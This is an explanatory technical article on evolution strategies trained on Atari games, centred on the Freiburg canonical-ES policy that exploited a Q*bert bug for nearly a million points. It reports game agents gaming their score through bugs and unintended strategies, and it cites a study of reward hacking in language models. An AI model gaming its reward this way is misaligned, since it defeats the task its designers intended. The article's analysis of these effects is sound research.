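# Evolution strategies and the Q*bert bug: large-scale black-box search on Atari games

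## Atari games as a test for learning programs

Evolution strategies are simple search methods from the 1970s. They change a solution at random and move it towards the changes that score well. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a very plain one to train neural networks on eight Atari games. In Q*bert, a trained network set off a bug that gave it close to a million points. The three Freiburg researchers could not explain why the game behaved this way. It is also not clear why this training run found the bug. The search method, the several hundred processors it ran on, or the rules under which the network trained and collected its score may have made the discovery likely.

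### The emulator and the score

The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, has a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory. A typical cartridge holds two to four kilobytes of game code. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes ALE, a research platform built on Stella, an open-source emulator that imitates the console in software on a modern computer. ALE accepts joystick input from an outside program and returns the screen image. The 18 possible inputs are the nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The console draws 60 screen images, or frames, a second, but ALE can run up to 6,000 a second. At that speed, a day's worth of play takes about a quarter of an hour.

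Bellemare and colleagues also wrote a layer that turns each game into a learning problem. For every supported game, it identifies the current score and whether the game is over. The reward is typically the change in score since the last frame, so if the score goes from 300 to 325, the reward is 25. The agent, the program that plays, receives no other information about the purpose of the game. Three pieces of code connect a joystick movement to a reward (the cartridge, the emulator and ALE's own layer), and a fault in any of them could award unintended points.

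An episode is one play of a game, from the start until the game ends or reaches a time limit. A few games need the limit. Bellemare and colleagues note that in Tennis, an agent could otherwise play forever by refusing to serve.

Old console games appealed to researchers because they vary a great deal, are hard enough for people to be interesting, and were made by somebody else, which keeps experimenters from tailoring the test to their own method. The drawback of using other people's games is that nobody wrote them to withstand millions of plays by a machine.

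Most later work uses ALE through another wrapper. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) gives the Atari games the same interface as board games and simulated robots, through which the agent sends an action and receives an observation, a reward and a flag for the end of the episode. Every environment has a version number because changing a game makes earlier and later results incomparable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran Q*bert through Gym. Newer libraries, such as *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), do much the same job.

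### One decision, from screen to joystick

Take a moment in the middle of a game. The emulator has just drawn a frame 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in a palette of 128 colours. The neural network that will choose the next joystick action, the policy, does not receive that image as it stands. Chrabaszcz and colleagues first put it through a series of steps that DeepMind's work on Atari had made standard:

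1. The agent makes a decision only on every fourth frame, so 15 times a second instead of 60. One such decision is a step.
2. For each pixel, the software compares the current frame with the one before it and keeps the higher value. The console drew some objects only on every other frame and relied on the slow fading of 1970s television screens to hide the gaps, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, explain. Without this step an enemy could simply be missing from the picture.
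3. The software converts the result to greyscale. In a game about the colour of cubes this throws something away, and the network has to tell cubes apart by their brightness.
4. It shrinks and crops the picture to 84 by 84 pixels, which cuts 33,600 values to 7,056.
5. It stacks this picture on the three that came out of the previous decisions. One still image does not show which way a ball is rolling. Four of them do, and together they cover about a fifth of a second.

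The policy takes in the stack, 28,224 numbers in all, and outputs one number for each available action. The agent performs the action with the highest number, and the emulator holds it until the next decision.

Using every fourth frame is a convention that doesn't suit every game. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used every third frame for Space Invaders because the lasers blink at a rate that makes them invisible to an agent with the usual setting. They also point out that many different internal states of the emulator look the same on the screen. No preprocessing can remove this limit, because the policy receives only the screen image.

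### Learning from single rewards and learning from totals

Reinforcement learning (RL) credits individual actions with the rewards that follow them. The method in the 2013 DeepMind paper, deep Q-network (DQN), uses a network to estimate how many points will follow each possible action if the agent plays as well as it can afterwards. Later points count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1.

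Training works by comparing two estimates. Suppose the agent is in situation s, takes action a, receives reward r and lands in situation s′. Before the move the network put the value of the action at Q(s, a). After the move a better estimate is available:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

This second estimate is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action a′. Training adjusts the network's parameters to move the first estimate towards the second. If a hop leads to a fall two steps later, successive updates pass the low value of the final step back to the hop that caused the fall. Mnih and colleagues kept the latest million frames in a memory and trained on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too similar. To make the agent explore, they had it choose every action at random at the start, and one in ten after the first million frames.

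A3C, the asynchronous advantage actor-critic, came three years later from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its network has two outputs. One gives a probability for each action, and the other, V, estimates the points still to come from the present situation. After a short run of k steps the algorithm works out the advantage:

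(discounted rewards over the k steps) + γᵏ · V(situation after k steps) − V(situation at the start)

If the result is positive, the game went better than V predicted, and training makes the chosen action more probable. A negative result makes the action less probable. Several copies of the agent play at the same time and update the same network. In the paper's comparison with DQN, they ran on 16 processor cores. A3C doesn't need the memory of old frames because copies in different parts of the game supply varied experience.

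Parallel hardware is therefore not unique to evolution. The same paper describes Gorila, an earlier RL system that spread DQN training over 130 machines. Anyone who attributes the Q*bert bug to more processors has to account for RL researchers having them too.

Evolution strategies are a form of black-box search, which ignores most of the information that DQN and A3C use. A black-box method fixes the policy's parameters, plays a whole episode, records the total score and then tries other parameters. DQN can learn from each of the 1,800 decisions in two minutes of play, while a black-box method learns only from the total score.

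That number is, however, the real final score, with no discount for points that come late, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues count not having to tune the discount factor among the advantages of evolution strategies. The search also does not need to work out which hop earned which points. If a network happens to score a large bonus near the end of an episode, its total rises above the other networks' totals, and that is enough to move the search toward it. DQN's training, by contrast, replaced each reward with +1, 0 or −1, so a large bonus in one step counted no more than the reward for a single cube.

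### The rules of Q*bert

Gottlieb released Q*bert as an arcade game in 1982, and Parker Brothers published the Atari 2600 version a year later. The player steers a creature that hops diagonally across a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour. When every cube has the target colour, the round ends and a new pyramid appears.

A hop over the edge costs a life, and so does a collision with a red ball, a purple ball or Coily, a snake that hatches when the purple ball reaches the bottom. Discs float beside the pyramid and carry Q*bert back to the top. If Coily is close behind when Q*bert boards one, the snake falls into space; according to Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1983), there is no other way to get rid of him. Two green characters are harmless to touch. Sam turns cubes back to their earlier colour, and catching the green ball freezes everyone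 else for a second. The manual gives these points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| A cube changes to the destination colour | 25 |
| Q*bert catches the green ball | 100 |
| Q*bert catches Sam | 300 |
| Q*bert lures Coily off the pyramid | 500 |
| The player completes a round | 3,100 |

Figures for the arcade machine do not apply to the home version. According to Arcade History's *Q*bert [Model PB5360]*, the home version has six rows of cubes instead of seven and awards no points for an intermediate colour, which earned 15 points in the arcade. Six rows make 21 cubes, so a player who colours the first pyramid earns 525 points for the cubes and then 3,100 for finishing. About 85 per cent of the round's 3,625 points therefore come with the last hop. Getting rid of Coily once earns as many points as colouring 20 cubes.

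In tests by Mnih and colleagues, random play averaged 157 points and their 2013 version of DQN averaged 1,952, less than the score for one completed round. Their human expert reached a median of 18,900, or roughly five rounds. The researchers attributed the gap between DQN and the expert to the need for a strategy that extends over a long stretch of play.

Each level has four rounds and its own colouring rule. In Level 2 a cube needs two landings to reach its final colour, and in Level 3 a second landing undoes the first. Level 5 repeats until the player loses their last life, so the rules don't limit the score.

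A Q*bert player starts with four lives. According to the Parker Brothers manual, the player earns another after the first five rounds and one for every four rounds after that. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, however, describe one of their agents earning an extra life with points. These descriptions conflict, so either the manual leaves something out or the researchers misread what they saw on the screen.

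### Bugs, unintended strategies and the score

A bug exploit scores points by using behaviour of the game or the emulator that its programmers did not intend. For example, a hypothetical game might store the number of lives in a single byte. If the player loses the last life in the same frame that a round ends, the count drops below zero and wraps round to 255, so a player who can time the loss correctly gets 255 lives.

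An unintended strategy follows the game's working rules but defeats the purpose of playing. In another invented example, based on level 3, a player could hop back and forth between two cubes and never finish the pyramid. Since a second landing turns a cube back, the player would collect 25 points each time one changed to the destination colour. The hopping doesn't depend on a coding error, so a programmer would have to change the scoring or the rules to stop it, whereas the lives counter could be repaired without otherwise changing the game.

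Sorting a real case into one group or the other requires knowing what the programmers intended. For a 1983 cartridge, there is little evidence of that, mostly the manual and the game's behavior.

In both invented cases the score goes up while the play gets no better. The first ALE results already contained real examples of this. In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues got their best scores from a policy that did nothing, because an agent that does not play loses no points. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment (2014)* nonetheless takes the view that a program can treat an Atari score as a reward "without issue". Machado and colleagues later warned more generally that a high score need not be a sign of progress in AI, since in some games an agent can circle through small rewards forever and ignore what a human player would regard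 as the main goal.

The Q*bert manual gives the object of the game as "To score as many points as possible by changing the color of the cubes". A person who reads this knows both the goal and how to reach it. ALE gives a learning program the points but not the instruction to change the color of the cubes.

Evolved networks had found gaps of this kind well before 2018. According to the 2013 DeepMind paper, networks from an earlier evolutionary method, HyperNEAT, exploited design flaws in several Atari games after training repeatedly on the same deterministic sequences. This was possible because, in the original version of ALE, every game starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same result. A search that finds a lucky series of moves can therefore replay it and collect the same points each time.

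## How evolution strategies search for a game-playing network

An evolution strategy (ES) treats a policy as a list of numbers, the weights of its neural network. The Freiburg network had about 1.7 million of them. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an ES could train Atari policies if enough processors shared the work. Chrabaszcz and colleagues then tried a simpler version. The two versions use scores differently to update the weights, which affects how far the search can move when a bug gives one candidate an extreme score.

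### OpenAI's version, step by step

Call the current list of weights θ, the centre. One round of OpenAI ES runs like this:

1. The algorithm draws a noise vector ε, with one random number for every weight in the network. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. It builds two candidates from that vector, θ + σε and θ − σε. The step size σ is a small constant that the experimenter chooses before training.
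3. Each candidate plays one episode, and the algorithm records the total score.
4. When all λ candidates have played, the algorithm sorts them and replaces each score with a rank r, from 0 for the worst to just under 1 for the best.
5. It multiplies every candidate's noise by its rank and adds up the results: g = (1/σλ) Σ rᵢ εᵢ. For the second member of a pair, εᵢ is the noise vector with its sign reversed.
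6. It hands g to an optimiser, a standard rule for turning a gradient into a step. Adam and gradient descent with momentum, the two options here, both average over recent rounds, so one noisy round cannot throw the search far off course. Weight decay also shrinks all the weights a little, because noise of a fixed size would have less and less effect on a network whose weights kept growing.

For example, a round might use only two noise vectors. If the first pair of candidates scores 525 and 300 and the second pair scores 350 and 325, the four scores in ascending order get the ranks 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. The first pair contributes (¾ − 0)ε₁ to the sum and the second contributes (½ − ¼)ε₂, so g weights the first vector three times as heavily as the second. g would be the same if the top score were a million instead of 525.

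The mirrored pairs reduce the noise in the estimate because two opposite candidates of similar rank nearly cancel out. Without the pairing, a candidate of middling rank would add about half its noise vector to the sum, even though its play gave no reason to move in that direction. Salimans and colleagues used the ranks to remove the influence of outliers and to make the search less likely to settle early on a mediocre solution.

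### Why weighted noise points uphill

Scores in Q*bert change in jumps of 25 points or more. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves the score as it was, and now and then it sends the creature over the edge. The score F therefore has no useful slope at the centre. ES works instead with the average score of all the candidates that the noise could produce:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)] = ∫ F(z) p(z) dz

Here z is a candidate and p is the normal distribution of candidates around θ. The averaging smooths out the jumps in F, so J has a slope even where F has none.

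In the integral, only p depends on θ. The derivative of p equals p times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

∇J(θ) = ∫ F(z) p(z) ∇log p(z) dz = E[F(z) ∇log p(z)]

For a normal distribution, log p(z) is −|z − θ|²/2σ² plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², and since z − θ = σε, this is simply ε/σ. So

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

An average over λ candidates approximates the expectation: (1/σλ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ. Step 5 uses this formula with ranks in place of scores, so g no longer estimates the slope of the average score, but the slope of a quantity that depends on the order of the candidates. Chrabaszcz and colleagues point out that the derivation is the same as that of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. Policy-gradient methods are the branch of RL that adjusts action probabilities directly, as A3C does. ES differs from them in randomizing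 the weights instead of the actions.

A few hundred samples give only a very rough estimate of a gradient in a million dimensions. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) tested ES on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits for which the exact gradient can be computed. The ES estimate had a correlation of only 3.9 per cent with the exact gradient, but the network still came within 1.70 per cent of the validation accuracy that ordinary gradient descent reached. ES can be up to 1,000 times slower than ordinary training on the same digits, according to *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), the blog post that accompanied OpenAI's paper. ES becomes competitive only on problems such as games, where RL also has to estimate its gradient from samples.

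Much of each step therefore moves the weights in directions unrelated to the score. Recent work on language models has found signs of this. According to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), ES moved a model's weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO, a common RL method for language models, did in the same number of updates, and the model lost earlier skills. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues found that a small share of larger weight changes produced nearly all the gain, and they attributed the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets.

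### Networks that always press the same button

Noise in the weights helps only if it changes what the network does, and with DeepMind's standard Atari network it often did not. Salimans and colleagues found that in some games, randomly perturbed networks tended to choose one action whatever was on the screen. A population of such networks would all earn similar scores, so their ranks would carry no information.

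Their remedy was virtual batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread over a batch of inputs. The virtual kind always uses the same reference batch, collected before training starts. The Freiburg program collected its batch by playing at random and saving each screen state with a probability of 1 per cent until it had 128. The rescaling makes an untrained network more sensitive to small differences between images, so candidates try a wider range of actions and occasionally pick up a reward. It adds little computation, because an episode has far more steps than the reference batch has images.

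Adding noise to the weights doesn't solve every exploration problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to fetch a key before anything else earns points. OpenAI notes that random actions occasionally reach the key, but a network with random weights is very unlikely to. Weight noise produces consistent habits, such as always hopping left when a certain shape appears. Some games reward these habits, while others require an odd sequence of moves.

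### Sharing a round among hundreds of processors

The candidates in a round don't depend on one another, so each processor, or worker, can test its own. After the round, all workers need the same new centre. They could each compute it if every noise vector were sent to every worker, but each vector contains a million or more numbers.

Salimans and colleagues avoided this with shared random seeds. A computer generates random numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. If every worker has the others' seeds, it can recreate their noise vectors, so each worker has to send only one number, its episode's score. In practice, each worker generates a large block of noise at the start of training and picks a random position in it for every perturbation. Noise from different rounds can overlap, but the researchers noticed no problems from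 this.

Policy-gradient workers have to exchange whole gradients, which makes the network connection between them a bottleneck. OpenAI found that this made it difficult to scale A3C by adding processors in an ordinary cloud service.

Processors still sat idle at times, because a round ends only when its longest episode does. To reduce this, Salimans and colleagues capped episode length and adjusted the cap during training. With a cap at twice the average length, for example, processors stay busy more than half the time even in the worst case.

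### What OpenAI ES achieved in 2017

The largest demonstration of scaling trained a simulated humanoid to walk. ES took about 11 hours to reach a score of 6,000 on one machine with 18 cores, and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total (the times are medians of seven runs). The larger cluster used slightly more computation, about 240 core-hours compared with 200.

For Atari, Salimans and colleagues trained on 51 games, with the same settings for all of them and 1 billion frames for each. With 720 processors a game took about an hour. They compared the results with the published scores of A3C after a day of training on 320 million frames. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. They also ran A2C, a variant of A3C whose copies update in step, and scored it under the same rules as ES. The averages hide large differences between games:

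| Game | ES, 1 hour | A3C, 1 day | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 11,200 | 106 | 1,358 |
| Zaxxon | 6,380 | 2,659 | 6 |
| Gravitar | 805 | 270 | 256 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 552 | 369 |
| Beam Rider | 744 | 13,236 | 4,439 |
| Demon Attack | 1,167 | 84,998 | 23,658 |

Q*bert was among the failures, at 147.5 points.

ES trained in an hour, while A3C, the RL method, took a day, but the two used similar amounts of computing by OpenAI's figures. OpenAI gives the A3C run as 32 cores for a day, or 768 core-hours, against 720 for ES. The A3C paper reports 16 cores, which would halve the RL figure and mean that ES used nearly twice as many core-hours. ES used three times as many frames but did less computation on each, because it needs no backpropagation (the backward pass through the network that computes gradients) and no second network output to predict future points. For the Q*bert bug, "more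 compute" can therefore mean more processors at once, more arithmetic in total, or more games played. OpenAI ES clearly used more processors at once and played more games.

Salimans and colleagues also reported that some humanoids trained with ES learned to walk sideways or backwards, which they never saw with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method. They took this as a sign that ES explores differently. But they gave no count of the gaits, so it is hard to tell how much of the variety came from the method rather than from running it many times.

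### The canonical evolution strategy

Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to know whether the results depended on OpenAI's particular algorithm. They went back to the (μ, λ) evolution strategy, which does without most of the machinery above:

1. The algorithm draws λ independent noise vectors and adds each, times σ, to the centre. There are no mirrored pairs.
2. Each of these offspring plays one episode.
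3. The algorithm sorts the offspring by score, keeps the noise vectors of the best μ, the parents, and throws the rest away.
4. It moves the centre by a weighted average of the noise it kept: θ_new = θ + σ Σ wⱼ εⱼ.

The Freiburg group's algorithm keeps virtual batch normalisation and the shared block of noise from OpenAI's version, but it doesn't use a gradient estimate, an optimiser or weight decay.

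Their λ was 798 because they had 400 processors and set one aside to test the centre, while the other 399 evaluated two offspring each per round. For μ they tried 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400. The best value differed from game to game, and they settled on 50 for all games. Canonical strategies normally adjust σ during the search, and the group included this at first. But with 1.7 million weights and at most a few thousand rounds, σ hardly changed, so they dropped the adjustment from their description of the algorithm.

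The weights depend only on a candidate's place in the order:

wᵢ = (ln(μ + 0.5) − ln i) / Σⱼ (ln(μ + 0.5) − ln j)

The sum in the denominator runs from j = 1 to μ. For μ = 50, it equals 47.62, and ln 50.5 is 3.922. The best offspring (i = 1, ln 1 = 0) has a weight of 3.922/47.62, or 8.2 per cent, and the fiftieth has a weight of ln(50.5/50)/47.62, or 0.02 per cent.

| Place | Weight | Weight of this place and all above it |
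|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 31% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 51% |
| 25 | 1.5% | 84% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 100% |

This calculation does not use the scores themselves. The top offspring gets 8.2 per cent whether it beats the runner-up by a single point or scores a million points to the runner-up's 5,000.

### What happens to a rare exploit

Suppose that one offspring out of 798 stumbles on a bug and scores a million. Random vectors in 1.7 million dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the other 49 parents neither help nor hinder movement in the winner's direction. The centre covers about 8 per cent of the distance towards the winner. The winning network itself then disappears, since the algorithm carries only the centre into the next round. (Genetic algorithms can keep a successful network unchanged.)

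In the next round, 798 new offspring start from a centre that has moved about a twelfth of the way towards the offspring that found the bug. If the bug needs a narrow combination of network weights, probably none of them will trigger it, and the new top scorers will move the centre elsewhere. But the small move may have made the bug slightly more common. If five offspring now find it and outscore everyone else, they receive 31 per cent of the weight in the next update. Ten would receive half, and 25 would receive 84 per cent, after which the centre moves quickly towards the exploit. A rare exploit therefore has to recur among the offspring before the centre settles on it, and its enormous payoff does not speed up the early rounds.

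OpenAI ES spreads weight even more evenly among its top candidates. With 798 candidates, the best one holds about 0.25 per cent of the total rank weight, and the second-best almost as much. The canonical strategy gives its best candidate roughly 33 times that share, which should favour discoveries that only a few offspring make. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's optimiser rescales the step afterwards. No experiment in the Freiburg paper separates this effect from the other differences between the two methods.

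Ignoring the size of a score is a design choice, and other evolution strategies do take size into account. The short code sample in OpenAI's post replaces ranks with z-scores, which are calculated by subtracting the round's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If 797 candidates score about the same and one scores a million, the winner gets a z-score of about 28 and each of the others about −0.04. The winner then has as much weight as all the others combined. With z-scores, one lucky episode could have moved the centre a long way in a single round.

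### Long episodes

The main theoretical argument for ES concerns the length of the game. An estimated gradient varies from sample to sample, and the more it varies, the more samples a method needs. Salimans and colleagues compare the simplest policy-gradient estimate with that of ES:

policy gradient: variance ≈ Var[score] × Var[Σₜ ∇log p(aₜ)]

ES: variance ≈ Var[score] × Var[∇log p(candidate)]

A policy-gradient agent makes a random choice at every step, so after T steps its gradient estimate contains T random terms. If these terms are uncorrelated, their variances add, and the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to T. An hour of play has 30 times as many decisions as two minutes, so its estimate has about 30 times the variance. In ES, all the randomness comes from one noise vector drawn before the game begins, so the variance of that term doesn't depend on the game's length.

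Salimans and colleagues trained ES on Pong in four runs, with the agent choosing an action every one, two, three or four frames. Choosing on every frame gives an episode four times as many steps as the usual setting of every four frames. All four runs learned at about the same pace and finished in around 100 updates, though the test covered only Pong, which is an easy game.

The argument assumes that both methods explore equally well and that single actions have little correlation with the final score. It also applies to RL without discounting or value estimates, which hardly anyone used on Atari. Discounting reduces the influence of distant rewards on the gradient. With γ = 0.99, a reward a minute away, or 900 decisions, counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value. The value estimate V in A3C has a similar effect because it replaces the rewards from the part of the game not yet played.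 Salimans and colleagues acknowledge both techniques and call discounting critical to RL's success on Atari, but they argue that both bias the gradient when an action has effects long afterwards. They therefore consider ES attractive for long games where actions have lasting effects and no good value estimate is available. A bug that takes minutes to set up and then yields points for a long time would fit that description fairly well.

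Theory suggests that the number of steps ES needs grows with the number of weights, which the comparison leaves out. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues in which the complexity of exploring in the weights grows with the square of their number, while the complexity of exploring in the actions grows with the fourth power of the episode's length. By that analysis, 1.7 million weights could easily outweigh any gain from long games. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters, not the size of the network. For example, a linear model that receives every input twice has twice as many weights but is no harder to train, provided the noise and the learning rate shrink to match. Of the two networks from the A3C paper, the larger one gave them slightly better results on average.

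### A cloud of policies

ES improves J(θ), which is an average over a cloud of networks around the centre. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue that ES therefore seeks regions where most of the neighbouring networks also do well, rather than a single good network. The traditional finite-difference method estimates the slope at one point by making tiny changes around it.

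They first showed the effect on artificial landscapes with only two parameters. In one, the reward rises along a steadily narrowing path. Finite differences followed the path to the end, while ES with a large σ stopped partway because too much of its cloud would have fallen off the sides further on. In another, a series of small peaks stood in front of the highest ground. Finite differences got stuck on the first peak, while ES with a large σ passed over all of them. A third had a hole at the top of a hill. ES placed its centre in the hole, where the reward was zero, because most of the cloud then lay on the high rim.

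An exploit that depends on precise weights resembles the narrow path. With raw scores, a very high score could make up for how few networks find the exploit. One million-point network among 798 raises the average of the cloud by about 1,250 points. With ranks, it can't make up for this, because the size of the network's lead no longer counts.

Lehman and colleagues then turned to the walking humanoid, with a network of about 167,000 weights. They took ten policies of similar quality from each of three methods (ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm), added noise with σ = 0.02 to the weights a thousand times, and measured how well the median perturbed policy still walked. ES policies held up significantly better than the others. This was partly to be expected, since ES had trained under exactly this noise and TRPO had not. The experiment still shows that ES ended up in a different kind of region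 of weight space, which was the claim being tested.

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, object that the distinction fades in large networks. In many dimensions, nearly all random noise vectors have about the same length, σ times the square root of the number of weights, which makes the formulas for the ES and finite-difference gradients almost identical. However, their version of finite differences takes steps as large as those of ES, whereas Lehman and colleagues meant tiny steps. Raisbeck and colleagues also say that the gradient the two methods share matches the slope at the centre only if σ is small. Whether the noise is large enough to matter depends on the problem. It was large enough in the humanoid task, where it disrupted the walking of the TRPO policies.

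Lehman and colleagues left open whether a policy that tolerates noise in its weights also tolerates changes in the game. Results from Chrabaszcz and colleagues at Freiburg suggest that it does not necessarily, since on some games even their best policies scored very differently depending on the starting state.

Qiu and colleagues have since used the cloud argument to claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking, roughly the language-model equivalent of an Atari agent exploiting a bug. They reason that the networks close to a hacked solution seldom score well. They trained a model with seven billion weights to give short answers, scoring only length. With little or no penalty for straying from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. ES earned similar rewards without such a penalty and did not produce nonsense. The evidence comes from one task and one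 model, with four runs per setting, and a stronger penalty also prevented the problem in GRPO. The Q*bert bug is a partial counterexample, because an evolution strategy did settle on an exploit. If the cloud argument is right, either quite a few neighbouring networks must have been able to trigger the bug, or the noise must have been small enough to stay within the region where the exploit worked.

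## What the canonical evolution strategy did in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues came across the Q*bert bug while comparing two search methods on eight games from Gym. They chose the games to cover a range of difficulty, from the simple Pong and Breakout to the complex Q*bert and Alien. The other four were Beam Rider, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

### The set-up

OpenAI had not released its code for the Atari games, so the group rewrote it with advice from Tim Salimans by email. They trained each method three times on every game. Each run took ten hours on 400 processors. Because each processor tested two offspring per round, one after the other, the group counted this as five hours on 800 processors and labelled the results "5 hours". They also saved the policy from each run after two hours or one billion frames, whichever came first, labelled it "1 hour", and compared its scores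 with those OpenAI had published.

A full run took 4,000 processor-hours, whereas OpenAI had used 720 per game. *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games* (Fuks, Awad and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from Freiburg, lists the 4,000 processor-hours as a drawback of the method. It also gives the step size σ as 0.01. The weights of an untrained network had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the noise was about a fifth as large as the initial weights.

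An episode ended when the agent had lost all its lives or reached a limit of 25,000 steps. The researchers let episodes continue past the first death to allow strategies that extend over several lives. The limit almost certainly counts decisions rather than frames, although their wording is ambiguous. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes that Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote, gives the limit as 100,000 frames, which is 25,000 decisions at four frames each. This allows nearly 28 minutes of play at the console's normal speed.

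After training, the group played each final policy for 30 episodes with fixed weights. Only the start differed between episodes, because each began with up to 30 idle actions.

### Results over the eight games

For each game, the researchers ranked each method's three runs by average score and paired runs of the same rank, which gave 24 pairs across all games. They applied a Mann-Whitney U test to each pair, which checks whether the scores in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. Canonical ES did significantly better in nine pairs and significantly worse in seven, with no significant difference in the other eight.

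The researchers concluded that canonical ES, a decades-old method, was competitive with OpenAI ES, and the results support little more than that. The test treats 30 episodes of one policy per method as its sample, so a significant result shows that two particular networks differ, but not that new runs of each method would rank the same way. The researchers also tuned μ for canonical ES and report no similar search for OpenAI ES.

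Canonical ES had the higher average score in all three pairs of runs on Alien and Q*bert, and OpenAI ES had the higher average in all three on Beam Rider and Space Invaders. In Pong, every OpenAI run reached a perfect 21, while the canonical runs averaged 21, 11.2 and −9.8.

Longer training helped canonical ES in 16 of its 24 runs, but both methods often spent long periods on a plateau. In Seaquest, most runs got stuck on a policy of diving to the sea floor and firing left and right until the submarine ran out of oxygen. Performance also varied between episodes. The best canonical policy in Breakout averaged 106 points with a standard deviation of 158. In some episodes it opened a hole in the wall and sent the ball through, as good RL agents do, and in others it lost almost immediately.

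Some policies pursued large rewards at the expense of the game. The best one in Space Invaders hit the mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where the enemies appear so that it could collect points for each new one. It kept waiting there after the invincibility ran out.

Fuks and colleagues later trained canonical ES five more times on seven of these eight games, with the same number of processors and hours. Most averages were close to the first set, such as 65 against 66 in Breakout and 79 against 78 in Enduro. Alien was lower, at about 4,060 against 5,260. They left out Q*bert, so there is no second estimate from these runs of how often the bug turns up.

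### The Q*bert scores

The table gives the average score over 30 episodes and the standard deviation. Each column is sorted by score separately, so a row may not show the same run at every snapshot.

| | Canonical ES, "1 hour" | Canonical ES, "5 hours" | OpenAI ES (Freiburg), "1 hour" | OpenAI ES (Freiburg), "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 8,275 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 |
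| Second | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 | 1,400 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Third | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 1,250 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

Salimans and colleagues reported a score of 147.5 for Q*bert, a little less than random play earned in DeepMind's tests. The Freiburg version of the same algorithm scored far higher even at its first snapshot. In the conference version of their paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to episode length. OpenAI adjusted the limit during training, while Freiburg kept it at 25,000 steps from the start. Freiburg's limit favoured policies that score over a long game. Chance may also have contributed, since OpenAI published a single run per game.

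Nine of the twelve entries have a deviation of zero. Those networks earned exactly the same score in all 30 episodes, so the idle actions at the start made no difference. The second canonical run after "5 hours" was almost as consistent. Points in Q*bert come in multiples of 25, and 28 episodes at 16,675 and two at 16,650 would produce that run's average of 16,673.3 and deviation of 6.2.

The worst of the three canonical runs finished at 5,137, lower than it had scored eight hours earlier. At that first snapshot, all three runs had averaged at least 5,850.

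At that first snapshot, each of the three policies scored the same modest total every time, so none was using the bug. The search must have settled on it later in the run. With OpenAI's limit of an hour on 720 processors, the experiment would have ended too soon to show the bug.

### What the average hides

The policy averaged 263,242 points with a deviation of 433,050, so it can't have scored close to that average in most games. The researchers report that it had a low score in 22 of the 30 episodes. In *meta_pop*, a public copy of the Freiburg program, liorfuks likewise writes that the bug appeared in 8 of 30 episodes, and that anyone who wants to see it should rerun the policy until it appears.

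The two groups of scores follow from these numbers. Suppose that the eight successful episodes all earned H points and the 22 others all earned L. Then

average: L + (8/30)(H − L) = 263,242

standard deviation: (H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30) = 433,050

The square root is 0.442, so H − L is about 979,000. Substituting this into the first equation gives L ≈ 2,100 and H ≈ 981,000. The other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by 29 instead of 30, gives L ≈ 6,500 and H ≈ 969,000. The deviation of 6.2 in the second run fits the first formula better. Real scores will have varied within each group, which would bring the two values slightly closer together. With either formula, the policy earned nearly a million points in about one game out of four and a few thousand in the rest.

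The median would therefore also have been a few thousand points. By median, the best canonical run was the second one, with 16,675, and the bug-finding policy was no better than an ordinary network from the first snapshot. A rank test also ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. The best OpenAI run earned 12,775 every time, which probably beats the canonical policy in the 22 episodes without the bug, so the million-point run would rank below it in that comparison.

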